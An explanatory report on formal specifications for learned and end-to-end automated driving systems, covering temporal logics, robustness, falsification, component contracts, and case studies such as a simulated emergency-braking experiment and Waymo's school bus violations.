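# Formal specifications of how a learned driving system must and must not behave

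## What a driving specification is and what it is written for

A driving specification describes what an automated vehicle must do and what it must never do. It is formal if it is written in a mathematical language with fixed meanings, so that a computer can work out whether a given drive obeys it. For example, a rule for people such as "Take care near roadworks" could be made precise as "Between the first roadworks sign and the last, the vehicle's speed stays below 25 miles per hour". A computer can check that rule once somebody has settled where the signs stand and how to measure the speed.

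The languages come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that developed around computer programs and digital circuits. Control engineers and roboticists later adopted them, and *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, reviews their use in cars. Industry has been slower to adopt them. Companies still mostly describe intended behaviour in carefully worded prose, according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, by Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), and largely limit formal specifications to systems where a malfunction would have unacceptable consequences, such as driverless airport shuttles.

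Car makers have a standard, ISO 26262, for functional safety, which concerns hazards from broken hardware and faulty software. Driving specifications mostly concern whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when every part works as built, which Sogokon and colleagues call nominal safety. The vehicle being specified is called the "ego vehicle" to distinguish it from other traffic.

### The system, its environment and the property

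A specification is one of three inputs to a formal check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a program called a verifier that takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and the specification, Φ (phi), which is the property to be checked. The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it does not. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools also attach a proof to a "yes".

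Suppose S is a car that starts to brake one second after the vehicle ahead does, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. E is a single lane with one vehicle ahead, which can slow by up to 8 metres per second every second. Φ is "the gap never falls below 2 metres". Both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, when the one ahead brakes as hard as it can. Two seconds later, it has travelled 24 metres and S has travelled 37. The gap is now 2 metres and shrinking at 10 metres per second, so Φ fails a moment later. The verifier returns "no", with this sequence of events as the counterexample.

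If we change only E, so that the vehicle ahead never slows by more than 4 metres per second each second, the gap from the same start never drops below 9 metres. The answer is now "yes", although the car is the same.

A "yes" from the verifier is therefore only as reliable as the model of the environment behind it, and traffic is hard to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables in an urban rush hour, let alone all the possible behaviours. If the model allows every conceivable behaviour, the verifier produces a great many counterexamples that could never happen on a road. The system itself is also a difficulty, because engineers know a circuit or a conventional program exactly, whereas a trained neural network consists of a large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Partly for such reasons, "verification" has a broad meaning in this field. Seshia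 and colleagues extend it to simulations that use rules of thumb to search for violations, as long as a formal property defines what counts as a violation, even though such a search proves nothing when it finds none.

### Modular stacks, end-to-end networks and hybrids

Different companies use different things as S. For example, a single camera image might show a residential street where a ball has just rolled out between two parked cars. The ball example comes from *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

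In a modular stack, the image passes through a chain of separate programs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists them as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

- Sensing delivers the image, along with readings from any other sensors.
- Perception, nowadays usually a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a type and a three-dimensional box around it. The ball appears on the list only if engineers included balls among the types to detect.
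- Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
- Planning computes a path and a speed. Here engineers must have attached a high cost to driving on towards a ball in a residential street, where a child may run after it, and a lower one on a motorway, where sharp braking may cause a worse accident than hitting the ball.
- Control converts the path into steering and braking.

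If the car fails to slow down, engineers can check the outputs in order to find the stage that went wrong. However, any information the boxes leave out is unavailable to all later stages.

In an end-to-end network, one trained model takes the same image and outputs a steering and braking command or a planned path. The model need not have any category for balls. If the car slows, it does so because the model was trained on many recordings of people slowing in similar scenes, or on simulated driving with rewards and penalties. Such a model can use cues that no list of objects contains; Tampuu and colleagues mention a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other surfaces. But the model has few intermediate outputs to inspect, so it is hard to find out why it made a mistake. In a post that Teslarati summarised, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, describes the company's system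 as one continuously trained network from sensors to controls.

Few current research models are that simple. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many systems with that label keep internal maps, object lists or grids of occupied space. These systems are end-to-end because developers train all these parts together to improve the final plan.

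Hybrid systems keep more of the older structure or add an outside check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one. The image of the ball would go to two networks at once. A fast network combines it with laser and radar readings, while a slower vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. Waymo trains the three networks together, but they also output explicit descriptions of objects and road elements, which a separate validation layer uses to check each path before the car follows it.

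NVIDIA instead runs two stacks in parallel, an end-to-end one for the core driving and a classical one for safety. Each stack generates a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese-language account of an industry summit that September.

End-to-end networks and hybrids are both on public roads in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network during 2024, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for highways. Tesla's driverless Cybercabs now carry paying passengers in Austin, and Wayve, a British company that also builds end-to-end networks, has launched a robotaxi in London, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. Among the hybrids, Waymo's cars have driven more than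 200 million miles without a driver, and the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's paired stacks.

The companies disagree about which design is safe enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale where it operates. The same article notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favour Waymo because of its long head start in testing.

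### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Seshia and colleagues use "end-to-end" in a second sense when they recommend specifying "end-to-end behavior". They mean the behaviour of the whole vehicle, or at least of some larger part that engineers can describe precisely, and are not recommending any kind of network. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is an end-to-end specification in this sense, and it applies equally to a modular stack, Tesla's network and a human driver.

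Their other name for it, "system-level specification", avoids the confusion. A component specification, by contrast, covers the inputs and outputs of one part, for example "the pedestrian detector marks every person within 50 metres". Seshia and colleagues favour system-level specifications because they expect them to be easier to write in most cases.

### The terms, on one drive through roadworks

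The remaining vocabulary is easiest to learn from one example trip. The ego vehicle is taking a passenger to the airport by freeway. On the way, cones close the right lane, and a temporary speed limit of 25 miles per hour applies until the last sign.

A trace is the record of such a drive over time. Here it might be a table with ten rows a second, giving the ego vehicle's position and speed, its distance to the nearest cone and the positions of the cars around it. The trace can come from a road or a simulator. A predicate is a statement that is true or false at any one moment, such as "the ego vehicle's speed is below 25 miles per hour" or "the ego vehicle is in the closed lane". A computer can mark each predicate true or false in every row of the trace. A specification defines which patterns of true and false are acceptable over the whole drive. Temporal logic is the usual notation for these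 patterns.

A safety property is a requirement that some stated thing never happens, such as "the ego vehicle is never in the closed lane". A single bad row in the trace violates it. A liveness property is a requirement that some stated thing eventually happens, such as "the ego vehicle reaches the airport". No recording, however long, can show that an open-ended liveness property has failed, since the car might still arrive, so engineers tend to add a deadline. Specifications need both kinds, because a car that stays in its garage meets every safety property. The standard combination, which Sogokon and colleagues call "reach-avoid", is to get from A to B without hitting anything.

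"Safety" in this technical sense need not involve danger. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example "stay in lane for all times", which is a safety property because of its form. Yet leaving the lane is acceptable in many situations, such as before a left turn, and a car in the right-hand lane at the roadworks has to do it. Conversely, Sogokon and colleagues observe that industrial safety requirements often include things that must happen on time. "After an emergency braking command, the car comes to a stop within five seconds" is about danger, but it requires an event instead of forbidding one.

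The drive takes place in closed loop, so the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If it brakes late for the cones, the next image shows them closer, and the driver behind reacts too. Replaying a recording is open loop. The recorded traffic moves but is, in the words of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), "completely indifferent to your actions". In closed loop, a learned system's small errors can lead to larger ones. A network trained on people who always kept to the middle of the lane has no examples of recovering from the edge, so a small error can take the car into situations unlike anything in its training. A system-level specification covers the resulting drive, including these errors.

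Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for a trace that breaks the specification. In the roadworks example, a program could vary the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the speed of a car alongside, and keep adjusting them to bring the ego vehicle closer to the closed lane. A trace that ends among the cones proves that the ego vehicle can break the specification, at least in simulation. A thousand traces without a violation are some evidence that it complies, but not proof.

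A runtime monitor is software that checks a vehicle against its specification while it drives. Its task is far easier than a verifier's because it checks only the current drive, not every drive that could occur. At the roadworks, it could reject a planned path that crosses the line of cones and substitute one that brakes. Waymo's validation layer similarly checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so its reliability needs separate evidence.

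The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. It might include freeways in dry weather and exclude them in snow. In terms of S, E and Φ, the ODD defines the environments in which the developer promises that the property will hold. Regulators decide separately where the system may drive. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had entered work zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets.

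### Training objectives and benchmark scores

Developers of learned systems already use two other formal measures of driving, neither of which is a specification. One is the training objective, a number that the learning process maximises or minimises. In imitation learning it is typically the difference between the model's output and what a human driver did. Suppose the human passed the cones in the middle of the open lane. Paths half a metre closer to the cones and half a metre further away differ from the recording by the same amount, so a simple distance measure penalises them equally, even if the closer one clips a cone. The recording also shows only what one driver did on one occasion, as Guan and colleagues stress, and other paths may have been just as good.

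Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, uses a reward instead, for example points for progress minus points for collisions. With this reward, enough progress can make up for an occasional collision, but no amount of progress can make up for breaking a rule such as "never enter the closed lane". Seshia and colleagues noted this mismatch between the yes-or-no specifications of formal methods and the costs and rewards of machine learning, and suggested narrowing it with specifications that also measure how far a drive is from breaking a rule.

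A benchmark score combines the results of many test drives into one number, so it can rise even as one kind of failure becomes more common. It also depends heavily on what the test measures. Guan and colleagues judge that open-loop scores for how closely a system's path matches a human's often miss collisions and broken traffic rules.

Company statistics have the same limitation. When Tesla released version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software in November 2026, it announced a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a person has to step in. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) points out that Tesla did not give the starting figure. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites an outside estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between such interventions. Even if that estimate is right, it shows only how often somebody had to take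 over, not which rules the car would otherwise have broken.

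## Why the specification covers the whole vehicle

A formal check needs a property to check, and nobody knows how to write one for a pedestrian detector. Seshia and colleagues start from this difficulty. Formal correctness requires a definition of "pedestrian" that a computer can apply to an image. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. The definition would have to separate the lists that show a pedestrian from those that do not. It would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man lying in the road, and exclude a shop-window dummy and a face on the side of a bus.

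Developers avoid the problem by paying people to label example images, then training a network to agree with the labels. These labels cover only the images in the collection, whereas a formal specification covers every image the camera could produce, though machine learning researchers often treat the labels as the specification. A hand-written detector would be no easier to specify, because engineers would still have no definition to check it against.

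### Specifying the vehicle instead

Seshia and colleagues therefore propose to begin with what the vehicle must do. For an emergency braking system, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the rule like this:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second", and Δ is a minimum distance. x_AV and x_env are the positions of the automated vehicle and a nearby object. The formula therefore requires the vehicle to be more than Δ away from every object whenever it is moving. It has no terms for a camera, image or network, so it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. A single fixed distance may be a poor rule for real traffic, however. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing likewise treats safety as a property of the whole car among traffic, roads and pedestrians.

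The rule is easiest to check in a simulator, because the program that draws the scene also stores the position of everything in it. On a real road, another perception system usually has to measure those positions, and it makes errors of its own. If the rule treats pedestrians differently from other objects, for example by requiring two metres from a person and half a metre from a traffic cone, checking it also requires identifying the pedestrians. Whoever built a simulated scene has already labelled them, but on the road a network again has to recognise them.

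The advocates of this approach have become more cautious. In October 2017, Seshia and colleagues wrote that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary" and that the minimum-distance property "should be straightforward" to specify. They dropped both statements in their July 2020 revision and now advise engineers to specify the vehicle's behavior first, then derive from that specification what the perception component has to get right. They also warn of "many nuances" in specifying, modelling and verifying even an emergency brake.

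### Networks with no parts to specify

An end-to-end network may have no separate object detector, so there may be no component to which a requirement such as "report every vehicle within 60 metres" could apply. The only defined data are the input pixels and the output, which is either commands or a planned path. A requirement that connects input to output, such as "brake if a child steps into the road", needs a definition of a child in pixels.

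Researchers can write some requirements for a network without such a definition. The most common is that any change to an image smaller than a set limit must leave the network's output the same, or nearly the same. A computer can check this for a given image, and the check is useful because changes too small for people to see have caused networks to misclassify images. But meeting this requirement does not show that a network drives safely, since a network that always outputs "straight on, same speed" also meets it.

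Another property of this type is that moving or enlarging a car in the picture should not change the answer to "is there a car?". Seshia and colleagues conclude that researchers must connect such properties to the purpose of the whole system, because some wrong answers matter much more than others. For the same reason, a proof about a steering network needs a model of the road as well as the network.

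### The emergency braking experiment

Even where a separate detector exists, its error rate is a poor guide to the vehicle's safety. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) demonstrated this in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, using a simulated car with an automatic emergency brake. The neural networks they used are now very old, but the experiment clearly shows how a rule for the vehicle can separate harmful perception errors from harmless ones.

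The simulated car drives towards a stationary vehicle, starting at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the gap only within 30 metres. Beyond that, braking depends on a camera and a network that classifies each picture as showing a car or not. If the network classifies a picture as showing a car, the system enters a warning mode and later brakes automatically if the driver does not. The specification is that the gap always stays above zero.

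Nobody could test every combination of speed, distance and picture, because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures. Dreossi and colleagues narrowed the search in five steps.

1. They replaced the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulated many starting speeds and distances. If the car crashed anyway, better perception would not have helped.
2. They replaced the network with one that is always wrong. If the car still stopped in time, they could treat the network's mistakes as harmless.
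3. They kept the speeds and distances that were safe with the perfect network and unsafe with the always-wrong one. They called this the region of uncertainty, and only here could the network's answer decide whether the car crashed.
4. They generated pictures for that region and looked for ones that the real network got wrong. Each picture showed a desert highway with one car on it. They varied only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, so they had three numbers to search instead of 1.8 million.
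5. They put the real network back and ran the whole simulation with those pictures.

One of the networks, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise them in either lane. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data had too few pictures of cars in the middle. In the table of AlexNet's results, robustness is positive if the car obeyed the rule throughout and negative if it did not.

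| Starting speed | Starting distance | Network's answer | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | missed the car | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | missed the car | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | missed the car | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | missed the car | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | missed the car | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | missed the car | 9.93 | no collision |
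| 27 mph | 45 m | recognised the car | 9.09 | no collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | recognised the car | 12.41 | no collision |

The network made the same mistake in the first six runs, and the car crashed in three of them. In the last two runs, the researchers repeated two of the crash scenarios with the other vehicle moved to one side, where the network recognised it. The car then stopped in time, which is good evidence that the missed detection had caused the earlier crashes.

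A second network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than five metres ahead. The error made no difference to this vehicle, because radar takes over within 30 metres. When it started so close to the other car, the vehicle crashed at almost any initial speed, whatever the network's output. In a test of the detector alone, the same error would look like one of the worst possible.

The harm a mistake does therefore depends on the rest of the car. If the same car had radar with a range of 60 metres, none of AlexNet's mistakes in this experiment would have mattered. A network with a high accuracy score can also have a dangerous weakness. In a second simulation, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows on the road, and it classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They then found a cluster of images that it misclassified, and most of these led the car to hit the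 cow.

Like other falsification methods, this one can find crashes, but failing to find one does not prove that none can occur. In the first experiment, a person also had to work out which pictures corresponded to which distances. The first two steps require replacing the detector's answer with a right or wrong one. An end-to-end network has no such answer to replace, so engineers can only search for crashes directly.

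### Parts that fail together

A vehicle can also break a rule because of the way its parts interact. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped while its red lights flash. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for these buses and then drive on. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

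Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The trouble began only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

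In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to five miles per hour and continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 citations for the same behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the path no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus.

Testing the software that predicts what a bus will do, or the software that keeps the car out of its way, on its own could easily have missed this problem. The filing gives no test results for the separate parts, so we can't tell from it whether the new predictions were worse as predictions than the old ones. The requirement "Stay stopped until the bus turns off its red lights" applies to the whole car, so a simulated drive past a bus loading passengers could reveal a violation whichever part engineers had changed.

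### Where the system ends

On the morning of 12 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars drove past a school bus in Austin, Texas, as students were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

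The bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of a five-lane street, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives the cars information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

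Whether the system met its specification depends on what counts as the system. If S, the system to be checked, is only the software in the car, then the assistant is part of E, the environment. A verifier could then return "yes" for this car by assuming that assistants answer correctly, which was false that morning. If S includes the assistant, then S broke the rule. The wider boundary fits the purpose of the rule better, because a wrong answer from an assistant in Michigan puts children in Austin at the same risk as a wrong answer from a network.

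Covering the whole vehicle also makes the specification longer, because engineers have to settle what the human assistant can see, how quickly he or she must reply, which questions the car may ask, and what it does with the answer. A strict rule would let the car pass only if its own perception also finds the signals off, and would otherwise make it wait. That might have kept the car in place on 12 January, but it could leave other cars stuck near a parked bus.

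The question the car sent was itself a perception question, and nobody has a formal definition for questions of that kind. Developers normally treat a person's answer to such a question as correct, which is how they get training labels, but in this case the person was wrong.

Investigators have looked at both Waymo's driving software and the people who assist it remotely. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the driving system performs around stopped school buses and whether it can follow the law there. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the use of remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet.

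The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added another Austin case, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives a forecast of 12 to 24 months for the final report.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the violations happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street.

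Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but somebody has to record a violation and act on it before a citation is issued, so there could have been more violations than citations.

### Working back to the parts

The school bus cases also show a drawback of specifying the whole vehicle, which is that engineers can't tell from a violation alone what to repair. Waymo's cars broke the same rule in September after a change to the prediction software and in January after a person gave a wrong answer.

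Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for the cause of a failure counterfactually, by changing one thing and checking whether the failure disappears. Dreossi and colleagues did this when they moved the other vehicle to where the network could recognise it. In a simulator with separate modules, engineers can change each module's output in turn. They may still find several possible repairs. Either a better classifier or a longer-range radar would have prevented the simulated crashes, and the specification does not determine which to choose.

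Car makers also divide their work by parts. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers first identify hazards of the whole vehicle and set safety goals for it. They then break these goals into requirements and assign each one to a piece of hardware or software. A company that supplies cameras needs a requirement it can test without the rest of the car. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* similarly treats an AI element as a subsystem, which engineers check together with its connections to the other parts.

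Another objection is that testing a whole vehicle is expensive. It takes a great deal of driving, and any change to one part can alter the behaviour of the rest. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, the fleet drove roughly 12 million miles between the broad release of the faulty software in mid-September and the decision to replace it on 30 October. Simulation is much cheaper than road testing, but Seshia and colleagues still consider it essential to check the parts of large systems separately and combine the results.

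All three objections apply mainly to a vehicle-level specification used alone. Researchers have developed several ways to derive requirements for the parts from it.

#### Contracts

A contract states what a part may assume and what it must then guarantee. Suppose a car must stop at least 2 metres before any stationary obstacle. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, reacts after one second, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It covers 20 metres before braking and just over 33 while braking. With the 2-metre margin, it needs a little more than 55 metres.

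The contract for the braking system could therefore be "Assume that the detector reports the obstacle from at least 56 metres away, and guarantee a stop in time". The detector's contract has to guarantee that report. If both parts meet their contracts, the car follows the rule. Separate teams can test the two parts. At 10 metres per second the car needs only about 20 metres to stop, so a detector with a range of 30 metres is good enough on slow streets but not on fast roads.

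However, the detector's contract contains the word "obstacle", which has no definition in pixels, so engineers can test the guarantee only against examples that people have labelled or a simulator has generated. The test results are also percentages. A detector that reports 99 of 100 obstacles in time has broken its contract once, and the risk to the car depends on whether other parts tend to fail at the same moment, as several cameras might in low sun. In 2020 Seshia and colleagues wrote that a theory of such contracts did not yet exist for AI-based systems.

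#### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the size of errors, so it depends less on defining categories. It states how far a perceived quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, may differ from its true value before the car could break its rule. If the detector in the example can overstate the distance by up to 4 metres, the car must start reacting when the measured distance is 60 metres, since the true distance may be only 56. In a simulator, engineers know both the measured and true distances and can compare them.

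The comparison covers only the simulated weather, light and roads. A detector whose distance error stays within 4 metres in sunshine may exceed that limit in fog. A limit on distance error also doesn't cover obstacles that the detector fails to report, which were the problem in the emergency braking experiment. The contract needs a separate requirement for missed objects, and to write it, engineers have to decide which objects the detector must report.

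#### Approximate specifications

The emergency braking experiment produced a set of speeds and distances at which the network's mistakes could matter, which is looser than a contract. Seshia and colleagues described such constraints as guidance on where to search for failures, not as a specification for the network. By 2020, they were calling the constraints a partial specification. The constraints are useful for deciding what to test first, but a supplier could not build a detector from them.

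Engineers can also infer requirements from data, a technique called specification mining. An algorithm could examine thousands of simulated drives and find, for instance, that the car kept its minimum distance whenever the detector reported the vehicle ahead within 0.4 seconds of its coming into range. Engineers could then adopt 0.4 seconds as a working requirement. Seshia and colleagues argued that a "likely specification" like this could be enough for testing a learned component.

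The algorithm can learn only from the drives it has. If none of them includes a truck that pulls out at short range, 0.4 seconds may be too slow when one does. A mined requirement can also describe what a detector does instead of what it should do, so engineers have to check it against the rule for the vehicle before relying on it.

#### Temporal logics for perception

Some researchers have extended temporal logic to describe the boxes and labels a detector produces over a series of images. A typical requirement is that if the detector reports a cyclist with high confidence in one image, it must report a cyclist in nearly the same place in the next, unless the cyclist has reached the edge of the image. A computer can check this on ordinary recordings without a definition of a cyclist or human-labeled images.

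The check finds detections that flicker or change category, but it misses consistent mistakes, so a detector that labels a cyclist as a post in every image passes. It also does not show which inconsistencies are dangerous. At 20 metres per second, with ten images a second, each missed image reduces the warning distance by 2 metres. If the detector in the contract example could otherwise report the obstacle at 60 metres, it can miss two images in a row and still leave the 56 metres required for braking, but missing a third breaks the contract. Engineers can work out this limit only from the rule for the vehicle.

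These methods work best where defined data pass from one part to another. A hybrid such as Waymo's still has explicit descriptions of objects that a contract can refer to. Engineers can also write contracts for the cameras and brakes on either side of an end-to-end network, and use a runtime monitor to check each path the network plans. But to reject a path that leads into an obstacle, the monitor needs its own obstacle detector, which needs a specification too.

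## Writing required and forbidden behaviour as formulas

Seshia and colleagues proposed a minimum-distance rule, "while moving, keep at least d metres from every object", that is short enough to test by hand, for example with d set to 1 metre.

This rule applies only while the car is moving, so a car that stays parked cannot break it, even if a lorry reverses into it. The rule also keeps the car out of some narrow streets. If the parked cars on either side leave a gap 3 metres wide and the ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, it has only 0.6 metres on each side even in the exact middle, so it can keep the rule only by stopping at the entrance to the street and staying there. The car can get stuck on a wide road too. If a cyclist pulls up 0.8 metres to its right at a red light, the car may not move off on green until the cyclist has gone.

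A smaller d would let the car into the street, but half a metre is much too close to a cyclist at 50 kilometres per hour. The distance therefore has to depend on speed and the kind of object. No value of d deals with the parked car, so the specification also needs a requirement to make progress, such as "reach the destination". If d is 1 metre, no drive can satisfy both requirements in the narrow street, so engineers must either rewrite one or decide which takes priority.

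Many published specifications do not require the car to make progress, and a car standing still in its lane would satisfy nearly all of these. Mehdipour and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed specify only safety properties, chiefly avoiding collisions, keeping clear of the car ahead, and staying in the lane or on the road.

### Always, eventually and until

Engineers usually write both kinds of requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. The standard version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its formulas combine predicates using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" (written ⇒) and four operators for time.

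| Formula | Read as | True at a given row of the trace if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true in this row and every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p is true in this row or some later one |
| X p | next p | p is true in the next row |
| p U q | p until q | q is true in this row or some later one, and p is true in every row before that |

On the drive through roadworks, the prohibition is G(not in the closed lane) and the requirement to make progress is F(at the airport). Operators can also be nested. For an airport shuttle that must keep returning to terminal 1, the formula is G(F(at terminal 1)), which means that at every moment another visit lies ahead. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) gives F(A and F(B and F C)) as the pattern for visiting three places in order.

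Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate LTL with this rule about pedestrians:

G [pedestrian on the road ⇒ (slow down U pedestrian on the sidewalk)]

Suppose she steps out in row 3 of the trace, the car slows until it stops in row 7, and she reaches the sidewalk in row 10. If "slow down" means the speed is falling, the car breaks the rule in row 8, because a stationary car cannot slow down. The engineer has to write "slow down or stand still" instead. The logic is correct in both versions, and the mistake is in how the first one defines a predicate.

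Pnueli's logic describes systems that run forever, such as an operating system, but a recording of a drive ends. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published a version for finite traces in 2013. The change matters mostly at the last row of a recording, where any formula that begins with "next" is false because no next row exists. A rule such as "always, in the next row, the car is in a lane" therefore fails on every recording, however well the car drives.

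A computer can also check whether any trace could satisfy a set of formulas, which is worth doing before testing a car against them. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL on finite traces, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the length of the formulas. The problem is somewhat easier if the traces have a maximum length. But the check would not find the conflict in the narrow street unless somebody had added the widths of the car and the gap, because the formulas alone contain no geometry.

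### Adding time limits and measurements

LTL specifies only the order of events, so a car that brakes an hour after the vehicle in front satisfies "if the vehicle in front brakes, the ego vehicle eventually brakes". Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so that F[0,2] means "within two seconds". Mehdipour and colleagues write "slow down and come to a complete stop within 5 seconds" as "slow down U[0,5] stopped".

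Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed, also has predicates that compare measured quantities with numbers. A speed limit over a drive of T seconds is G[0,T](v < 13.9), where v is the speed in metres per second. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL is the logic researchers most often choose for rules of the road.

Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires a self-parking car to reach its space by a fixed time, so a car that never leaves the entrance breaks the rule once that time passes. Someone still has to choose the deadline, and if it is too short, a car that waits for pedestrians to cross will also break the rule.

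### Robustness

LTL gives only "true" or "false", so a car that exceeds the limit by a hair gets the same result as one at twice the limit. STL also has a numerical measure, robustness. For a predicate such as v < 13.9, robustness is the margin, 13.9 − v. The rest follows from a few rules:

- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over all the rows, and "eventually" takes the largest.

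Suppose the speed limit is 13.9 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, and a car's sampled speeds are 12, 13 and 14.5. The margins below the limit are 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6. The robustness of the rule "always below the limit" is the smallest margin, −0.6, because the car broke the rule by 0.6 metres per second at its highest sampled speed. The robustness of "eventually below the limit" on the same trace is the largest margin, 1.9.

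"Until" needs more steps. At the roadworks, the car must stay below 25 miles per hour until it reaches the last sign. The trace has one row per second.

| Second | Speed (mph) | Margin below 25 mph | Distance past the sign (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | −19 |
| 1 | 22 | 3 | −9 |
| 2 | 26 | −1 | 2 |

If the waiting ends at a given row, the result is the smallest of the sign's value in that row and the speed margins in all earlier rows. The result is −19 for second 0, −9 for second 1 (the smaller of −9 and 1), and 1 for second 2 (the smallest of 2, 1 and 3). The robustness of the whole formula is the largest of these results, 1. The speed of 26 miles per hour in the last row does not lower the robustness, because the car has reached the sign by then.

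That calculation compared metres with miles per hour, and mixing units like this is a known weakness of robustness. Grover and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall in a room at 18 degrees or more. A robustness of −20 could mean that the robot is 20 millimetres too close to the wall or that the room is 20 degrees too cold. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but then they have to decide how many degrees too cold is as bad as a centimetre too close.

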